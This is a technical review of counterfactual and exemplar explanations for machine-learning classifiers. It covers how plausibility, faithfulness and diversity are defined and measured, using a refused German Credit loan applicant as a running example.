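# Diversity and Plausibility in Generated Counterfactual and Exemplar Explanations

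## Explaining a decision by generated examples

Banks, hospitals, courts and employers use machine-learning models to classify people, for example as good or bad credit risks, likely or unlikely to reoffend, or healthy or at risk of a disease. Such a model can have an inner state of millions of numbers, and showing them to the person affected explains very little. One family of explanation methods shows examples instead. A *counterfactual* is an input altered so that the model gives a different, specified decision. For a refused loan application, it could be the same application with a shorter repayment term, which the model would have approved. An *exemplar* is an input that the model treats like the one in question, or that typifies a class or a unit of the model. For the refused loan, it could be a similar application that the model also turned down.

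Philosophers, including David Lewis in 1973, analysed "what if" statements by asking what happens in the closest possible world where the condition holds. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell applied this idea to automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They argued that European data protection law at the time contained no binding right to an explanation, and that counterfactuals were worth offering anyway. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit score. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that people in her position do have a right to an explanation. A complex formula does not satisfy that right, but a national court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a variation in her data would have changed the result, which is close to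 a counterfactual.

### One refused loan

The German Credit dataset, a standard test in this field, describes loan applicants by 20 features and labels each a good or bad risk. In *Counterfactual Explanations Using Optimization With Constraint Learning*, Maragno, Röber and Birbil (2022) trained a model on it and followed one applicant in detail. The applicant is 25, rents a home, has held the current job for one to four years, has an overdrawn account and no known savings, and wants to borrow 1,371 Deutsche Mark over 24 months. The instalments would take 4 per cent of disposable income. The model rates this person a bad risk. Suppose the bank therefore refuses the loan.

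The model is a *classifier*, a function $f$ that takes a list of feature values $x$ and returns a decision. Each applicant is a point in a space with one axis per feature. The classifier divides this space into a region of approval and a region of refusal, separated by a surface called the *decision boundary*. Maragno and colleagues used a linear support vector machine, which has a flat boundary, whereas a neural network's boundary can bend and fold.

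A counterfactual for the applicant is a point $x'$ on the approval side. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) uses "counterfactual explanation" only for the advice drawn from this point and stated in a plain sentence, such as that a salary of £50,000 instead of £35,000 would have secured the loan.

An exemplar is a case that received the same decision, such as another young tenant with an overdrawn account whom the model also rejected. It gives the applicant an idea of whom the model groups them with, but doesn't show them how to get a different decision. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, cite two user studies in which people preferred counterfactuals to explanations by past cases. An exemplar can be a real record, though for images it is often synthetic. A *generator* is any procedure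 that produces explanatory examples, whether by optimisation, search or sampling.

### The 2017 formulation

Most later generators modify a single optimisation problem, which Wachter and colleagues wrote as

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $x$ is the original applicant, $x'$ is the candidate counterfactual, $f(x')$ is the model's score for the candidate, and $y'$ is the score the applicant wants. The squared difference between the two scores shrinks as the candidate gets closer to the desired decision. The second term, $d(x, x')$, is the distance between the candidate and the original, and it discourages larger changes than necessary.

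The weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of reaching the target score relative to keeping the distance small. Maximising over $\lambda$ forces the solution to close the gap between $f(x')$ and $y'$, because while any gap remains, raising $\lambda$ increases the whole expression without limit. The problem is then equivalent to finding the smallest change that produces the target score. In practice the solver finds the best $x'$ for a given $\lambda$, raises $\lambda$, and repeats until the score is close enough. The search keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts one data point, so it can use the same optimisers that fit the weights to data during training.

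Everything then depends on what counts as a small change. Wachter and colleagues proposed

$$d(x, x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$: take each person's distance from the median value, then take the median of those distances. If half of all applicants ask for a term within six months of the median term, the MAD is six months, and a change of twelve months costs 2. Features that vary a lot across the population are therefore cheap to move. Adding up absolute differences also tends to leave most features untouched, whereas squared differences favour many small changes.

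The choice of distance function strongly affects which features a counterfactual changes. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, then searched for changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. With unscaled squared distance, the search mostly changed the grade-point average, because its numerical range is much narrower than the exam's, and proposed grade-point averages of −1.6 and 8.4. With the MAD-weighted distance, the search left the grade-point average unchanged and altered the exam score, along with race for the black students.

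The squared gap can also lead to more change than the applicant needs. If a bank approves every score above 0.5, it would approve a candidate counterfactual at 0.55, but with a target of 1 the formula still penalises it. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2020) replaced the squared gap with a loss that falls to zero once the score is safely past the threshold.

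### Validity, proximity and sparsity

Three measures follow from this set-up. *Validity* is whether the model gives the counterfactual the desired decision. *Proximity* is how close the counterfactual is to the original input. *Sparsity* is how few features it changes. The table shows some of the counterfactuals that Maragno and colleagues computed for the refused applicant, all of them valid. Features not shown in the table are unchanged.

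| | Term (months) | Amount (DM) | Instalments (% of income) | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 24 | 1,371.26 | 4.0 | 25 |
| Nearest | 15.02 | −333.52 | 3.86 | 27.04 |
| Few changes, option 1 | 7.12 | 1,371.26 | 4.0 | 25 |
| Few changes, option 2 | 24 | 1,371.26 | 1.96 | 26.63 |
| Few changes, option 3 | 24 | 1,371.26 | 4.0 | 75.52 |

Many generators return some invalid counterfactuals, which don't lead to the intended decision. When Maragno and colleagues ran four earlier methods on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, average validity was between 0.67 and 0.80, where 1 means that every counterfactual was valid. Their own solver, which treats the intended decision as a hard constraint, scored 1.

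How meaningful proximity is depends on the distance measure. The "nearest" row changes the loan amount by 1,705 marks, while option 1 changes only the term, by 17 months. Option 1 is far nearer in raw units, so the solver must have measured distance on rescaled features.

The same two rows also show that proximity and sparsity can conflict. The nearest counterfactual changes four features. When the researchers added a penalty for each altered feature, the solver changed only the repayment term. Applicants may well prefer the second kind of counterfactual, since a single instruction is easier to understand and follow, even when it requires a larger change.

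### Why the nearest counterfactual disappoints

The nearest counterfactual is valid and close, but it describes a person who could not exist, because nobody can borrow −333.52 marks. *CARE* (2021) has the same problem in its own loan example, where the applicant must have a negative income.

A rule that amounts must be positive prevents that error, but subtler errors come from combinations of values. Mothilal and colleagues give the example of advice to obtain a higher degree and become younger. Option 1 has a less obvious fault of this kind, because each value is unremarkable alone. Repaying 1,371 marks in 7.12 months instead of 24 raises the monthly payment from about 57 marks to about 193, before interest, yet the counterfactual still lists the instalments as 4 per cent of disposable income. Both can be true only if the applicant's income has more than tripled. *Plausibility* is how well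 an example fits the distribution, or the known rules, of real data.

Option 3 fails for a different reason. It changes only the person's age, from 25 to 75. This follows the solver's rule that age may only increase, but it is useless to someone who needs the money this year. The missing property is usually called *actionability*, which means that the person can make the change in real life, such as by reducing a debt.

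Developers can lock features that nobody can alter, but many obstacles vary from person to person. One applicant could repay faster with help from family, another could not, and the bank cannot tell from its data which is which. A generator that returns one counterfactual therefore has a fair chance of returning the one change that this applicant cannot make. Wachter and colleagues saw this problem in 2017 and suggested offering several different counterfactuals. *Diversity* is how much the examples in one set differ from each other. In *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations*, Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that it is better to let users choose, since nobody knows their needs in advance. Given all three options, the applicant can ignore the first and third and consider the second, which means waiting about 20 months and halving the share of income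 that goes on instalments.

Diversity and plausibility do not guarantee each other. When Maragno and colleagues generated three counterfactuals before adding any limits on the values, one had a loan of −2,873 marks, which made it different from the others but implausible. Both criteria are still standard in the field, and *PAR* (2026) lists them alongside validity, proximity and actionability.

### The data manifold and latent space

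Real inputs lie in a very small part of the input space, called the *data manifold*. Most combinations of values for 20 credit features describe no real person, and an image made of random pixel values is almost always grey noise.

Data points lie on a curved manifold, much as cities lie on the surface of the Earth. The shortest line from London to Tokyo runs through solid rock, so travellers take a longer route along the surface. Verma and colleagues draw two similar paths from a refused applicant across the decision boundary, a short one that leaves the manifold and a longer one that follows it. Both end at valid counterfactuals. In the loan example in *Simple Steps to Success* (2023), the short path can take the applicant off the manifold without making them a better borrower, whereas following the data arguably makes them a better one.

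Tiny changes to a photograph, barely visible to a person, can flip a classifier's label. Researchers call these altered images adversarial perturbations, and mathematically they are nearest counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues suggested that such images lie slightly outside the space of real ones, and concluded that whether a counterfactual comes from a possible world matters at least as much as how close it is to the original.

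One remedy is to search in a *latent space*, the compressed set of coordinates in which a generative model represents inputs. The model learns from real data how to turn a short list of numbers into a full input, so a search that varies those numbers changes many features at once, in ways that the data support. For loans, one latent coordinate might raise the amount and the term together, because larger loans usually run longer. The model learns its coordinates from a finite sample, so they can be wrong, especially where data are sparse. *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (2019) proposed finding advice by short paths along the data manifold, the surface near which real inputs lie, and *FACE* (2019) sought paths through regions dense with real data.

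### Advice and debugging

Counterfactuals serve two main groups. People affected by a decision want to know what to do next, or whether they have grounds to contest it. Developers want to know whether the model works as intended.

Plausibility is nearly indispensable for advice. An applicant who follows an implausible recommendation may spend months attempting a change that is impossible or has side effects nobody mentioned. Verma and colleagues point out that the advice holds only if the bank is still using the same model when the applicant returns.

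A developer can learn from examples that an applicant should never receive. The example of the 75-year-old shows that age alone can outweigh an overdrawn account and a lack of savings, which a bank might want to look into before a regulator does. The example of the negative loan shows that the model keeps rewarding smaller amounts below zero because it is linear. No real customer will request a negative loan, though, so a developer looking for errors that harm actual applicants still needs plausible examples.

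The kind of diversity that is useful also differs between the two uses. Laugel and colleagues argue that an applicant benefits from a choice of actions, such as a shorter term, a guarantor or smaller instalments, and gains little from examples that are merely far apart in feature space. They make an exception for debugging, where such examples can show the local shape of the decision boundary.

The developer also has reason to want many counterfactuals when auditing a model for discrimination. If the search changes a person's race to obtain a better outcome, as it did for the black law students, the decision depends on race. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the decision is independent of race, because each counterfactual describes only some of the facts on which a decision depends.

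## What plausibility means and how it is measured

A loan of −333 marks fails any sensible test of plausibility, but most cases are less clear-cut, partly because researchers use "plausibility" for at least four different properties. Vivier-Ardisson, Forel and colleagues (2024) noted in *CF-OPT* that the literature on counterfactuals had not converged on a definition.

### Four meanings

One meaning is statistical: a plausible example lies in a dense region of the data, where many real inputs fall. Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, gave this an exact form. They call a counterfactual δ-plausible if it solves

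$$\arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y' \;\text{ and }\; p(x', y') \ge \delta$$

Here $p(x', y')$ is the density of real inputs of the desired class at the point $x'$, and $\delta$ is the lowest density that counts as plausible. The search is still for the nearest counterfactual, but only among points where this density is at least $\delta$.

A second meaning is closeness to real cases of the target class, which is stricter than closeness to the data as a whole. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, give the example of a house that a model values below £500,000 until bedrooms are added and nothing else is changed. The altered house is still fairly ordinary among all houses, since only one value has changed, but it is unusual among houses worth more than £500,000 because its floor area is typical of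 a cheaper one. Artelt and Hammer's definition identifies the altered house as implausible because it uses the density of the target class, whereas a density estimated from all houses could miss the problem.

Plausibility can also mean that an example obeys known rules or causal relations between features. Advice to earn a degree and become younger is implausible in this sense. Mothilal and colleagues generate counterfactuals and then remove those that break causal rules, while the generator DANCE adds a penalty based on a graph of dependencies between features. Artelt and Hammer (2021), in *Convex optimization for actionable & plausible counterfactual explanations*, included linear dependencies in the search. Their solver chooses an action, and a correlation matrix determines how related features change as a result. For one flower in the Iris dataset, which records four measurements per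 plant, the ordinary closest counterfactual lowered the first measurement by 1.53 standard deviations. With correlations included, the solver instead lowered the fourth by 1.37, which, according to the matrix, would also lower the third by about 0.23. Correlations are a crude substitute for causal knowledge because they miss nonlinear relations and do not show which feature affects the other.

Finally, an example can be plausible if it looks real to a person. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, found several versions of this idea in psychology. Depending on the psychologist, a plausible event is one that a person can easily imagine, that is likely, that resembles what actually happened, or that fits what the person already knows. A credit officer and a first-time borrower could therefore disagree about whether an example is plausible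 and both be right.

The four meanings often agree, but not always. For example, a typing error in a bank's records is a real data point that breaks a rule, while a record of a 90-year-old medical student breaks no rule but lies far from most of the data.

### Proximity, actionability and faithfulness

The counterfactual nearest to the original input can be as implausible as the negative loan, because proximity measures only its distance from that input, while plausibility depends on how it compares with other people's data.

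Actionability depends on where the person starts. A 45-year-old homeowner with savings is an ordinary approved applicant, but our 25-year-old tenant cannot become one this year. Conversely, the tenant could easily ask to repay the whole loan in a week, but applicants almost never do.

*Faithfulness* is how well a counterfactual agrees with what the model has learned about the data. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) define it and distinguish it from plausibility in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*. A plausible counterfactual looks like a draw from $p(x \mid y')$, the true distribution of inputs in the target class, while a faithful one looks like a draw from $p_\theta(x \mid y')$, the distribution implied by the model's parameters $\theta$. The two distributions are nearly the same if the model has learned the data well, but if it has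 learned unrealistic patterns, a faithful counterfactual will look unrealistic too.

### Estimated density

Nobody knows the true density of loan applicants, so every density score relies on an estimate. A *kernel density estimator* places a small hill over each training case $x_i$ and adds up their heights at the point in question:

$$\hat p(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i \, k(x, x_i)$$

The function $k$ determines the shape of the hills, and the weights $\alpha_i$ determine their sizes. Researchers usually report the logarithm of the density because densities in many dimensions are tiny. A higher log-density means a more plausible example.

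This estimator works well as a score but badly as a constraint, since a landscape of thousands of hills is hard to optimise over. Artelt and Hammer therefore fitted a *Gaussian mixture*, which describes the data with a few large bell-shaped clusters, and approximated the density at each point by the contribution of the largest cluster alone. The approximation never exceeds the mixture's density, so a counterfactual that passes the test also passes under the full mixture. For a single cluster $j$ with centre $\mu_j$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_j$, the requirement becomes

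$$(x' - \mu_j)^\top \Sigma_j^{-1} (x' - \mu_j) + c_j \le -2 \log \delta$$

where $c_j$ is a constant. Geometrically, $x'$ must lie inside an ellipsoid around the cluster's centre. For many standard classifiers, finding the nearest valid point inside an ellipsoid is a convex problem, which a solver can handle quickly and exactly. The solver does this for every cluster in turn and keeps the result closest to the original. In the experiments, the time per case rose from about 30 to 70 milliseconds.

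The table gives their median results for a softmax regression, a simple linear classifier, with and without the density constraint.

| Dataset | Log-density, unconstrained | Log-density, constrained | Distance, unconstrained | Distance, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | −34.55 | −0.75 | 1.80 | 4.06 |
| Digits | −164.03 | −112.40 | 36.74 | 110.10 |
| Wine | −82.31 | −37.58 | 5.19 | 49.59 |
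| Breast cancer | −46.52 | −27.0 | 33.26 | 81.47 |
| House prices | −39.51 | −38.12 | 5.0 | 9.54 |

Density and distance both rose on every dataset, but the gain in density relative to the increase in distance varied enormously. For Iris, distance slightly more than doubled and density became about 500 trillion times higher. For house prices, distance nearly doubled and density rose by a factor of four.

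Small images of handwritten digits illustrate these numbers. For each image, the researchers asked for the nearest image that the classifier would label as another randomly chosen digit. Most of the unconstrained counterfactuals looked like adversarial examples. A reader could still recognise the original digit but could not guess the requested one. Most of the density-constrained counterfactuals looked like the requested digit. Artelt and Hammer found a similar contrast in their 2021 paper using a different method, which built each counterfactual from ten learned image components. In both papers they warned that looking at a few samples is no substitute for a proper user study.

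Log-density has two weaknesses as a measure of plausibility. First, its scale depends on the dataset, the estimator and the number of dimensions, so a score of −38, which is good for the wine dataset, can't be interpreted without knowing all three. Second, in many dimensions the densest point is not typical of the data. Suppose a generative model describes images by 64 latent coordinates that follow a standard bell curve. The density is highest at the origin, where every coordinate is zero, yet almost all real images have codes about 8 (the square root of 64) away from it. Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues therefore define the plausible region as a thin shell at that distance instead of a ball around the origin.

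### Distance to real cases and outlier scores

A simpler approach skips the density and measures how far the counterfactual lies from real members of the target class. One version uses only the nearest member. It is easy to explain to a user ("someone almost exactly like this got the loan"), but the nearest member may itself be an outlier or an error. Altmeyer and colleagues average over a sample $X_{y'}$ of the class instead:

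$$\text{implausibility}(x') = \frac{1}{|X_{y'}|} \sum_{x \in X_{y'}} \text{dist}(x', x)$$

Averaging the distance to the real cases dilutes the effect of a single bad record, but it favours the middle of the class even when no real cases lie there. If the real cases form a ring of radius 1, a point at the empty centre has an average distance of 1 and a point on the ring has an average distance of about 1.27, so the impossible example at the centre gets the better score.

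Outlier detectors offer another way to score single examples. The *local outlier factor* compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are:

$$\mathrm{LOF}_k(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{b \in N_k(x)} \frac{\mathrm{lrd}_k(b)}{\mathrm{lrd}_k(x)}$$

$N_k(x)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest real cases. The local density $\mathrm{lrd}_k(x)$ is one divided by the average distance from $x$ to those neighbours, with very short distances rounded up to keep the result stable. A score near 1 means the point is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a score well above 1 marks an outlier. Because the comparison is local, a member of a sparse but genuine cluster can have a normal score. But the score depends on $k$ and on how the analyst scales the features.

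An *isolation forest* starts from the idea that unusual points are easy to fence off. The algorithm repeatedly picks a feature at random and splits the data at a random value, until each case sits alone. It does this for many random trees and converts the average number of splits $E[h(x)]$ into a score:

$$s(x) = 2^{-E[h(x)]/c(n)}$$

The constant $c(n)$ is the expected average number of splits needed to isolate a point in a tree built from $n$ cases. With 256 cases it is about 10.2, so a point that takes 4 splits on average scores 0.76, which is suspicious, and one that takes 12 scores 0.44, which is normal. The method is fast and needs no distance function. Because each split uses one feature, the method detects extreme values better than odd combinations of ordinary values, which are the subtler failure in counterfactuals.

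### Autoencoders and Fréchet distance for images

Pixel-by-pixel distances between images are nearly useless for judging whether an image looks real. One alternative uses an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an input into a short code and reconstructs the input from that code. An autoencoder trained on photographs of houses reconstructs a new photograph of a house well and a random pattern badly, so its reconstruction error indicates how unusual an input is.

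Van Looveren and Klaise developed two scores from this idea. Both use $AE_q$, an autoencoder trained only on the target class $q$:

$$\mathrm{IM1}(x') = \frac{\lVert x' - AE_q(x') \rVert_2^2}{\lVert x' - AE_p(x') \rVert_2^2 + \epsilon} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{IM2}(x') = \frac{\lVert AE_q(x') - AE(x') \rVert_2^2}{\lVert x' \rVert_1 + \epsilon}$$

In IM1, $AE_p$ is an autoencoder for the original class $p$. A value below 1 means the target-class autoencoder reconstructs the counterfactual better, so the image resembles the target class more than the class it came from. In IM2, $AE$ is an autoencoder for the whole dataset. A low value means the two reconstructions are similar, which is meant to indicate that the image fits both the target class and the data in general. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

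Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, found serious faults in these scores. An almost completely black image scored better on IM2 than a recognisable figure eight, presumably because an image with nearly no content is easy to reconstruct. One of two equally realistic digits scored twice as well as the other on IM1. Rescaling the pixels from [0, 1] to [−0.5, 0.5] changed IM2 so much that comparing results across the two settings would have reversed the ranking of two methods. On photographs of faces, both scores were almost the same for three generators whose output looked very different. IM1 ranged only from 0.98 to 1.03, and the most realistic generator had the worst value.

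The *Fréchet inception distance*, or FID, compares two whole sets of images. A pretrained network, normally one called Inception, turns each image into a list of numbers that describe its content. The score then compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of those numbers for the real images with those for the generated ones:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2\sqrt{\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2}\big)$$

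*Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) measures realism with FID, the standard score for image generators, where lower is better. FID cannot score a single image. It also does not measure how each counterfactual relates to its original, so a generator that returned random realistic photographs would score very well.

Hvilshøj and colleagues also found that FID can give better scores to adversarial changes. They computed it with a smaller network suited to small images and compared Wachter and colleagues' method with a generative one on handwritten digits. The generative method produced digits that looked far more like the target class, but it scored worse (37.9) than Wachter and colleagues' method (24.9), which barely altered the originals. On faces, FID worked as intended and gave the generative method the better score, 98 against 206.

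They address this with a second classifier, which they call an oracle. Adversarial changes tend to depend on quirks of one model, so a separately trained model should often disagree about them. On the same digits, the oracle agreed with the first classifier on 92 per cent of the generative method's counterfactuals and 48 per cent of the others. They recommend reporting both a realism score such as FID and a check of this kind. Some adversarial changes fool several models at once, so agreement is evidence of a real change but doesn't prove it.

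### Rare people, small groups and invisible changes

All these measures equate plausible with common, at least to some degree, but real people are often uncommon. In the experiments described above, Artelt and Hammer set the density threshold $\delta$ at the median density of the real training cases in the target class. About half of the real people in that class would fail this test. A lower threshold would reject fewer real people but accept more impossible examples. A low density therefore shows that an example is unusual, but doesn't show that it is impossible.

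Some plausibility measures underrate members of small groups. Suppose that 90 per cent of approved applicants are salaried and 10 per cent are self-employed, and that the two groups form tight clusters 10 units apart. The average distance to approved applicants is about 1 for a salaried person and 9 for a self-employed one. A fictitious applicant halfway between the clusters, unlike any real one, scores 5 and so counts as more plausible than a real self-employed person. The distance to the nearest real case ranks the two correctly, at roughly 0 for the self-employed applicant and 5 for the fictitious one. The local outlier factor also does so as long as the small group has more than $k$ members. If it has fewer, its members' neighbourhoods include salaried applicants and the whole group starts to look anomalous. A bank that filters its advice with the wrong measure could advise self-employed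 applicants to become employees.

Adversarial changes cause the opposite error, in which an implausible example is judged plausible. Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues studied a system that takes a map from the game *Warcraft*, predicts how hard each patch of terrain is to cross, and computes the shortest path. An unconstrained search changed the path by altering the map so faintly that the researchers had to magnify the alterations tenfold to show them. An autoencoder compresses its input and so tends to discard such faint patterns. Its output still closely matches the altered map, so the reconstruction error is small and the map passes as plausible.

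One test of plausibility checks the decision as well as the picture. An autoencoder reconstructs the altered map, and the system computes costs for the reconstruction. If the new path is no longer a good one on the reconstructed map, the alteration was probably adversarial, because its effect was lost in compression. On 40 adversarial and 40 plausible maps, this test separated the two groups better than reconstruction error did. The same test would work for a loan model, by reconstructing the counterfactual applicant and checking whether the model still approves the loan.

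### Plausible examples that hide the model's faults

A deeper objection to plausibility is that it can make a bad model look good. Altmeyer and colleagues trained a simple network to classify handwritten digits with over 90 per cent accuracy, then used three generators to turn a nine into a seven. Wachter and colleagues' method returned an image almost indistinguishable from the nine. Schut and colleagues' 2021 method, which searches for inputs that the model classifies with high confidence, returned what looked like an adversarial example. REVISE, the latent-space method from *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, returned something much more like a seven. The network assigned all three images a very high probability of being a seven.

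A developer who saw only the third image would conclude that the network has learned what a seven looks like. The other two show that it also classifies images as sevens when no person would read them that way. REVISE produces good sevens because a separate generative model has learned to draw them, and the network under examination only has to classify them as sevens.

Artelt and Hammer had already proved a result that supports the same conclusion, although they presented it as a computational convenience. If a classifier never makes mistakes, it gives the desired label to every point where the target class has positive density. The condition $f(x') = y'$ is then redundant, and the nearest plausible counterfactual depends only on the data. For a single input, the classifier only needs to be right about that input and about the nearest sufficiently dense point of each other class. In their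 digit experiment, a softmax regression and a decision tree gave different unconstrained counterfactuals but nearly identical density-constrained ones. An applicant who receives a density-constrained counterfactual learns what approved applicants tend to be like, but little about the bank's model.

The reply from Altmeyer and colleagues is to pursue faithfulness first and accept whatever plausibility the model allows. Their generator, ECCCo, needs no separate generative model. It uses the *energy* that the classifier assigns to an input, which is the negative of its raw score for the target class, so that low energy marks what the model treats as a strong member. The search minimises

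$$L(f(x'), y') + \lambda_1\, d(x, x') + \lambda_2\, \mathcal{E}_\theta(x' \mid y') + \lambda_3\, \Omega(x')$$

$L$ pushes the counterfactual towards the desired class, $d$ keeps it close to the original input, and $\mathcal{E}_\theta$ is the energy. The last term, $\Omega$, penalises uncertainty. It comes from *conformal prediction*, which uses held-out data to find the set of labels that the model cannot reasonably exclude for an input. $\Omega$ grows with the size of that set.

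To measure faithfulness, they draw samples from the classifier itself. They start from random noise and repeatedly move towards lower energy, with a little randomness at each step, until they reach inputs that are typical of the class according to the model. Unfaithfulness uses the same formula as implausibility, but measures the counterfactual's average distance from these samples instead of from real cases. The table shows results on California Housing, a dataset of house values; lower scores are better. The ordinary networks were trained only to classify, while the generative ones, called joint energy models, were also trained to produce realistic inputs. ECCCo+ is a variant that searches in a space with fewer dimensions.

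| Generator | Ordinary networks: unfaithfulness | Ordinary networks: implausibility | Generative networks: unfaithfulness | Generative networks: implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |

REVISE's implausibility is nearly the same for both kinds of network (0.58 and 0.59), so a developer could not tell from its examples which model had learned the data better. ECCCo's implausibility falls from 1.94 for the first kind to 0.69 for the second. This contrast supports the objection rather well and makes ECCCo more useful than REVISE for debugging.

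The evidence that ECCCo is more faithful is weaker. Its advantage over REVISE is about 7 per cent on the ordinary networks and zero on the generative ones. For a simple network on handwritten digits, the scores are 0.243 and 0.248. The measure also favours ECCCo because the same energy function guides its search and produces the samples that define faithfulness. An applicant whose bank uses an ordinary network would get a less plausible example from ECCCo than from the 2017 method.

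### Changing the model instead

If a faithful explanation of a poor model is bound to be implausible, the remaining option is to train a better model. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) does this by generating counterfactuals during training. In each round, the procedure samples training cases, picks a random target class for each, and searches for counterfactuals using the current model. It then adjusts the model to lower the energy of real members of the target class and raise the energy of the counterfactuals, which makes implausible counterfactuals harder to reach in the next round. As the counterfactuals come to resemble real cases, the two adjustments cancel out.

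The search also passes through intermediate points that differ only slightly from the original. The procedure reuses these points as adversarial examples and trains the model to give them the original label.

The largest reduction in implausibility, 90 per cent, was on an artificial dataset of concentric circles. On three of the four real tabular datasets, the average distance to target-class cases fell by about 10 per cent, and on the fourth, a set of census records, it did not change measurably. A second measure, the *maximum mean discrepancy*, compares the whole set of counterfactuals with the whole set of real cases and is zero only if the two distributions match. It avoids the problem of the empty centre, and it fell by 25 to 63 per cent on the tabular data. On handwritten digits, the average distance fell by 6 per cent, and the maximum mean discrepancy was too noisy to interpret.

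The models also became much more robust to adversarial attacks, mostly with little loss of ordinary accuracy. Validity fell on some datasets, from 0.99 to 0.68 on the census data and from 1.0 to 0.72 on a set of credit card clients. Altmeyer and colleagues argue that this is not a defect, because the training removes easy but implausible solutions and a longer search can find others. The drop is still a drawback for an applicant waiting for advice.

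The method can also protect features that people cannot change, such as age. If age is protected, the procedure ignores differences in age when it compares counterfactuals with real cases, which pushes the model to rely more on other features. The model's sensitivity to age dropped to zero on the credit card data but rose from 0.16 to 0.71 on another credit dataset, Give Me Some Credit, so developers would have to check the effect each time.

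This helps only if someone is willing to retrain the model. Switching to counterfactual training halfway through the process still brought improvements, so a bank might not have to train a model from scratch.

### Whether plausibility helps people

Automatic scores are easy to compute, but that does not show that they track anything people benefit from. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) warn that an explanation can be plausible to humans without being faithful to the model, and vice versa. A person who sees a strange explanation cannot tell whether the explanation method or the model has failed. Ratings of the same explanation also vary with the task and the rater's cultural background.

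Kuhl and colleagues ran what they describe as the first user study of whether a plausibility constraint helps, and they expected that it would. Participants played zookeepers who fed a pack of aliens mixtures of five plants and had to work out which mixtures were nutritious. Good mixtures made the pack grow and bad ones made it shrink. The hidden rule was that one plant drove growth, but only when the amount of a second plant, a third, or both fell within a certain range. The game had twelve rounds, and after every second round it showed players what they could have chosen instead for a better result. One group saw the closest counterfactual. The other saw only counterfactuals that appeared in the model's training data, which the researchers used as a stand-in for plausibility.

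Of 100 recruits, 74 passed the checks for attention and effort. The group with the closest counterfactuals did better in the last two rounds, when its packs were significantly larger, by 0.69 and 1.10 standard deviations. The difference over the whole game was not significant. The groups did not differ in how fast they decided or in how well they could name the plants that mattered.

The researchers suggest that people find a counterfactual believable when it resembles what they actually did, so the closest ones were psychologically more plausible. Smaller changes may also be easier to learn from. Players could choose any mixture, and the researchers deliberately thinned out the training data so that the two kinds of counterfactual would differ. The plausibility constraint therefore ruled out mixtures that were possible but absent from the sample. This made the advice more distant without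 serving the main purpose of plausibility, which is to avoid impossible suggestions. Players also knew nothing about alien diets, so they could not spot an implausible suggestion the way a loan applicant would spot a negative income.

Although the two groups of players performed differently, they rated the feedback as about equally helpful (3.70 and 3.64 on average) and equally easy to understand. A study that only asked for people's opinions of the explanations would have missed the difference in performance.

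## What diversity means and how it is measured

Diversity is a property of a set of examples, whereas plausibility can be judged one example at a time. Suppose the bank tells the 25-year-old tenant that it would have approved the loan with a term of seven, six or five months. Each counterfactual may be plausible, but together they amount to one piece of advice. Whether the set counts as diverse depends on how the counterfactuals are required to differ.

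### Criteria, feature values and actions

Laugel and colleagues compared 33 generators that return several counterfactuals and sorted them by the kind of difference they aim for.

Some generators vary the *criteria*, producing counterfactuals that balance properties such as proximity and sparsity differently. For example, the tenant's nearest counterfactual changed four features, while the sparser one changed only the repayment term.

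Other methods vary the *feature values* so that the counterfactuals lie far apart in feature space. A generator can divide the space into regions, such as age groups, and search for one counterfactual in each, or it can directly maximise the distances between counterfactuals.

A third group varies the *actions* the counterfactuals call for. One counterfactual might shorten the term and another reduce the instalments, or two might change the same feature in opposite directions. Some generators in this group use a decision tree, which decides through a series of yes-or-no questions, and select counterfactuals that end on different branches.

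Two counterfactuals can have very different feature values but require the same action, as with loan terms of seven months and two months. They can also be close together in feature space but require different actions, as with a slightly shorter term and a slightly smaller loan. Of the 33 generators, 24 vary feature values (one of these also varies the criteria), six vary actions and three vary only the criteria.

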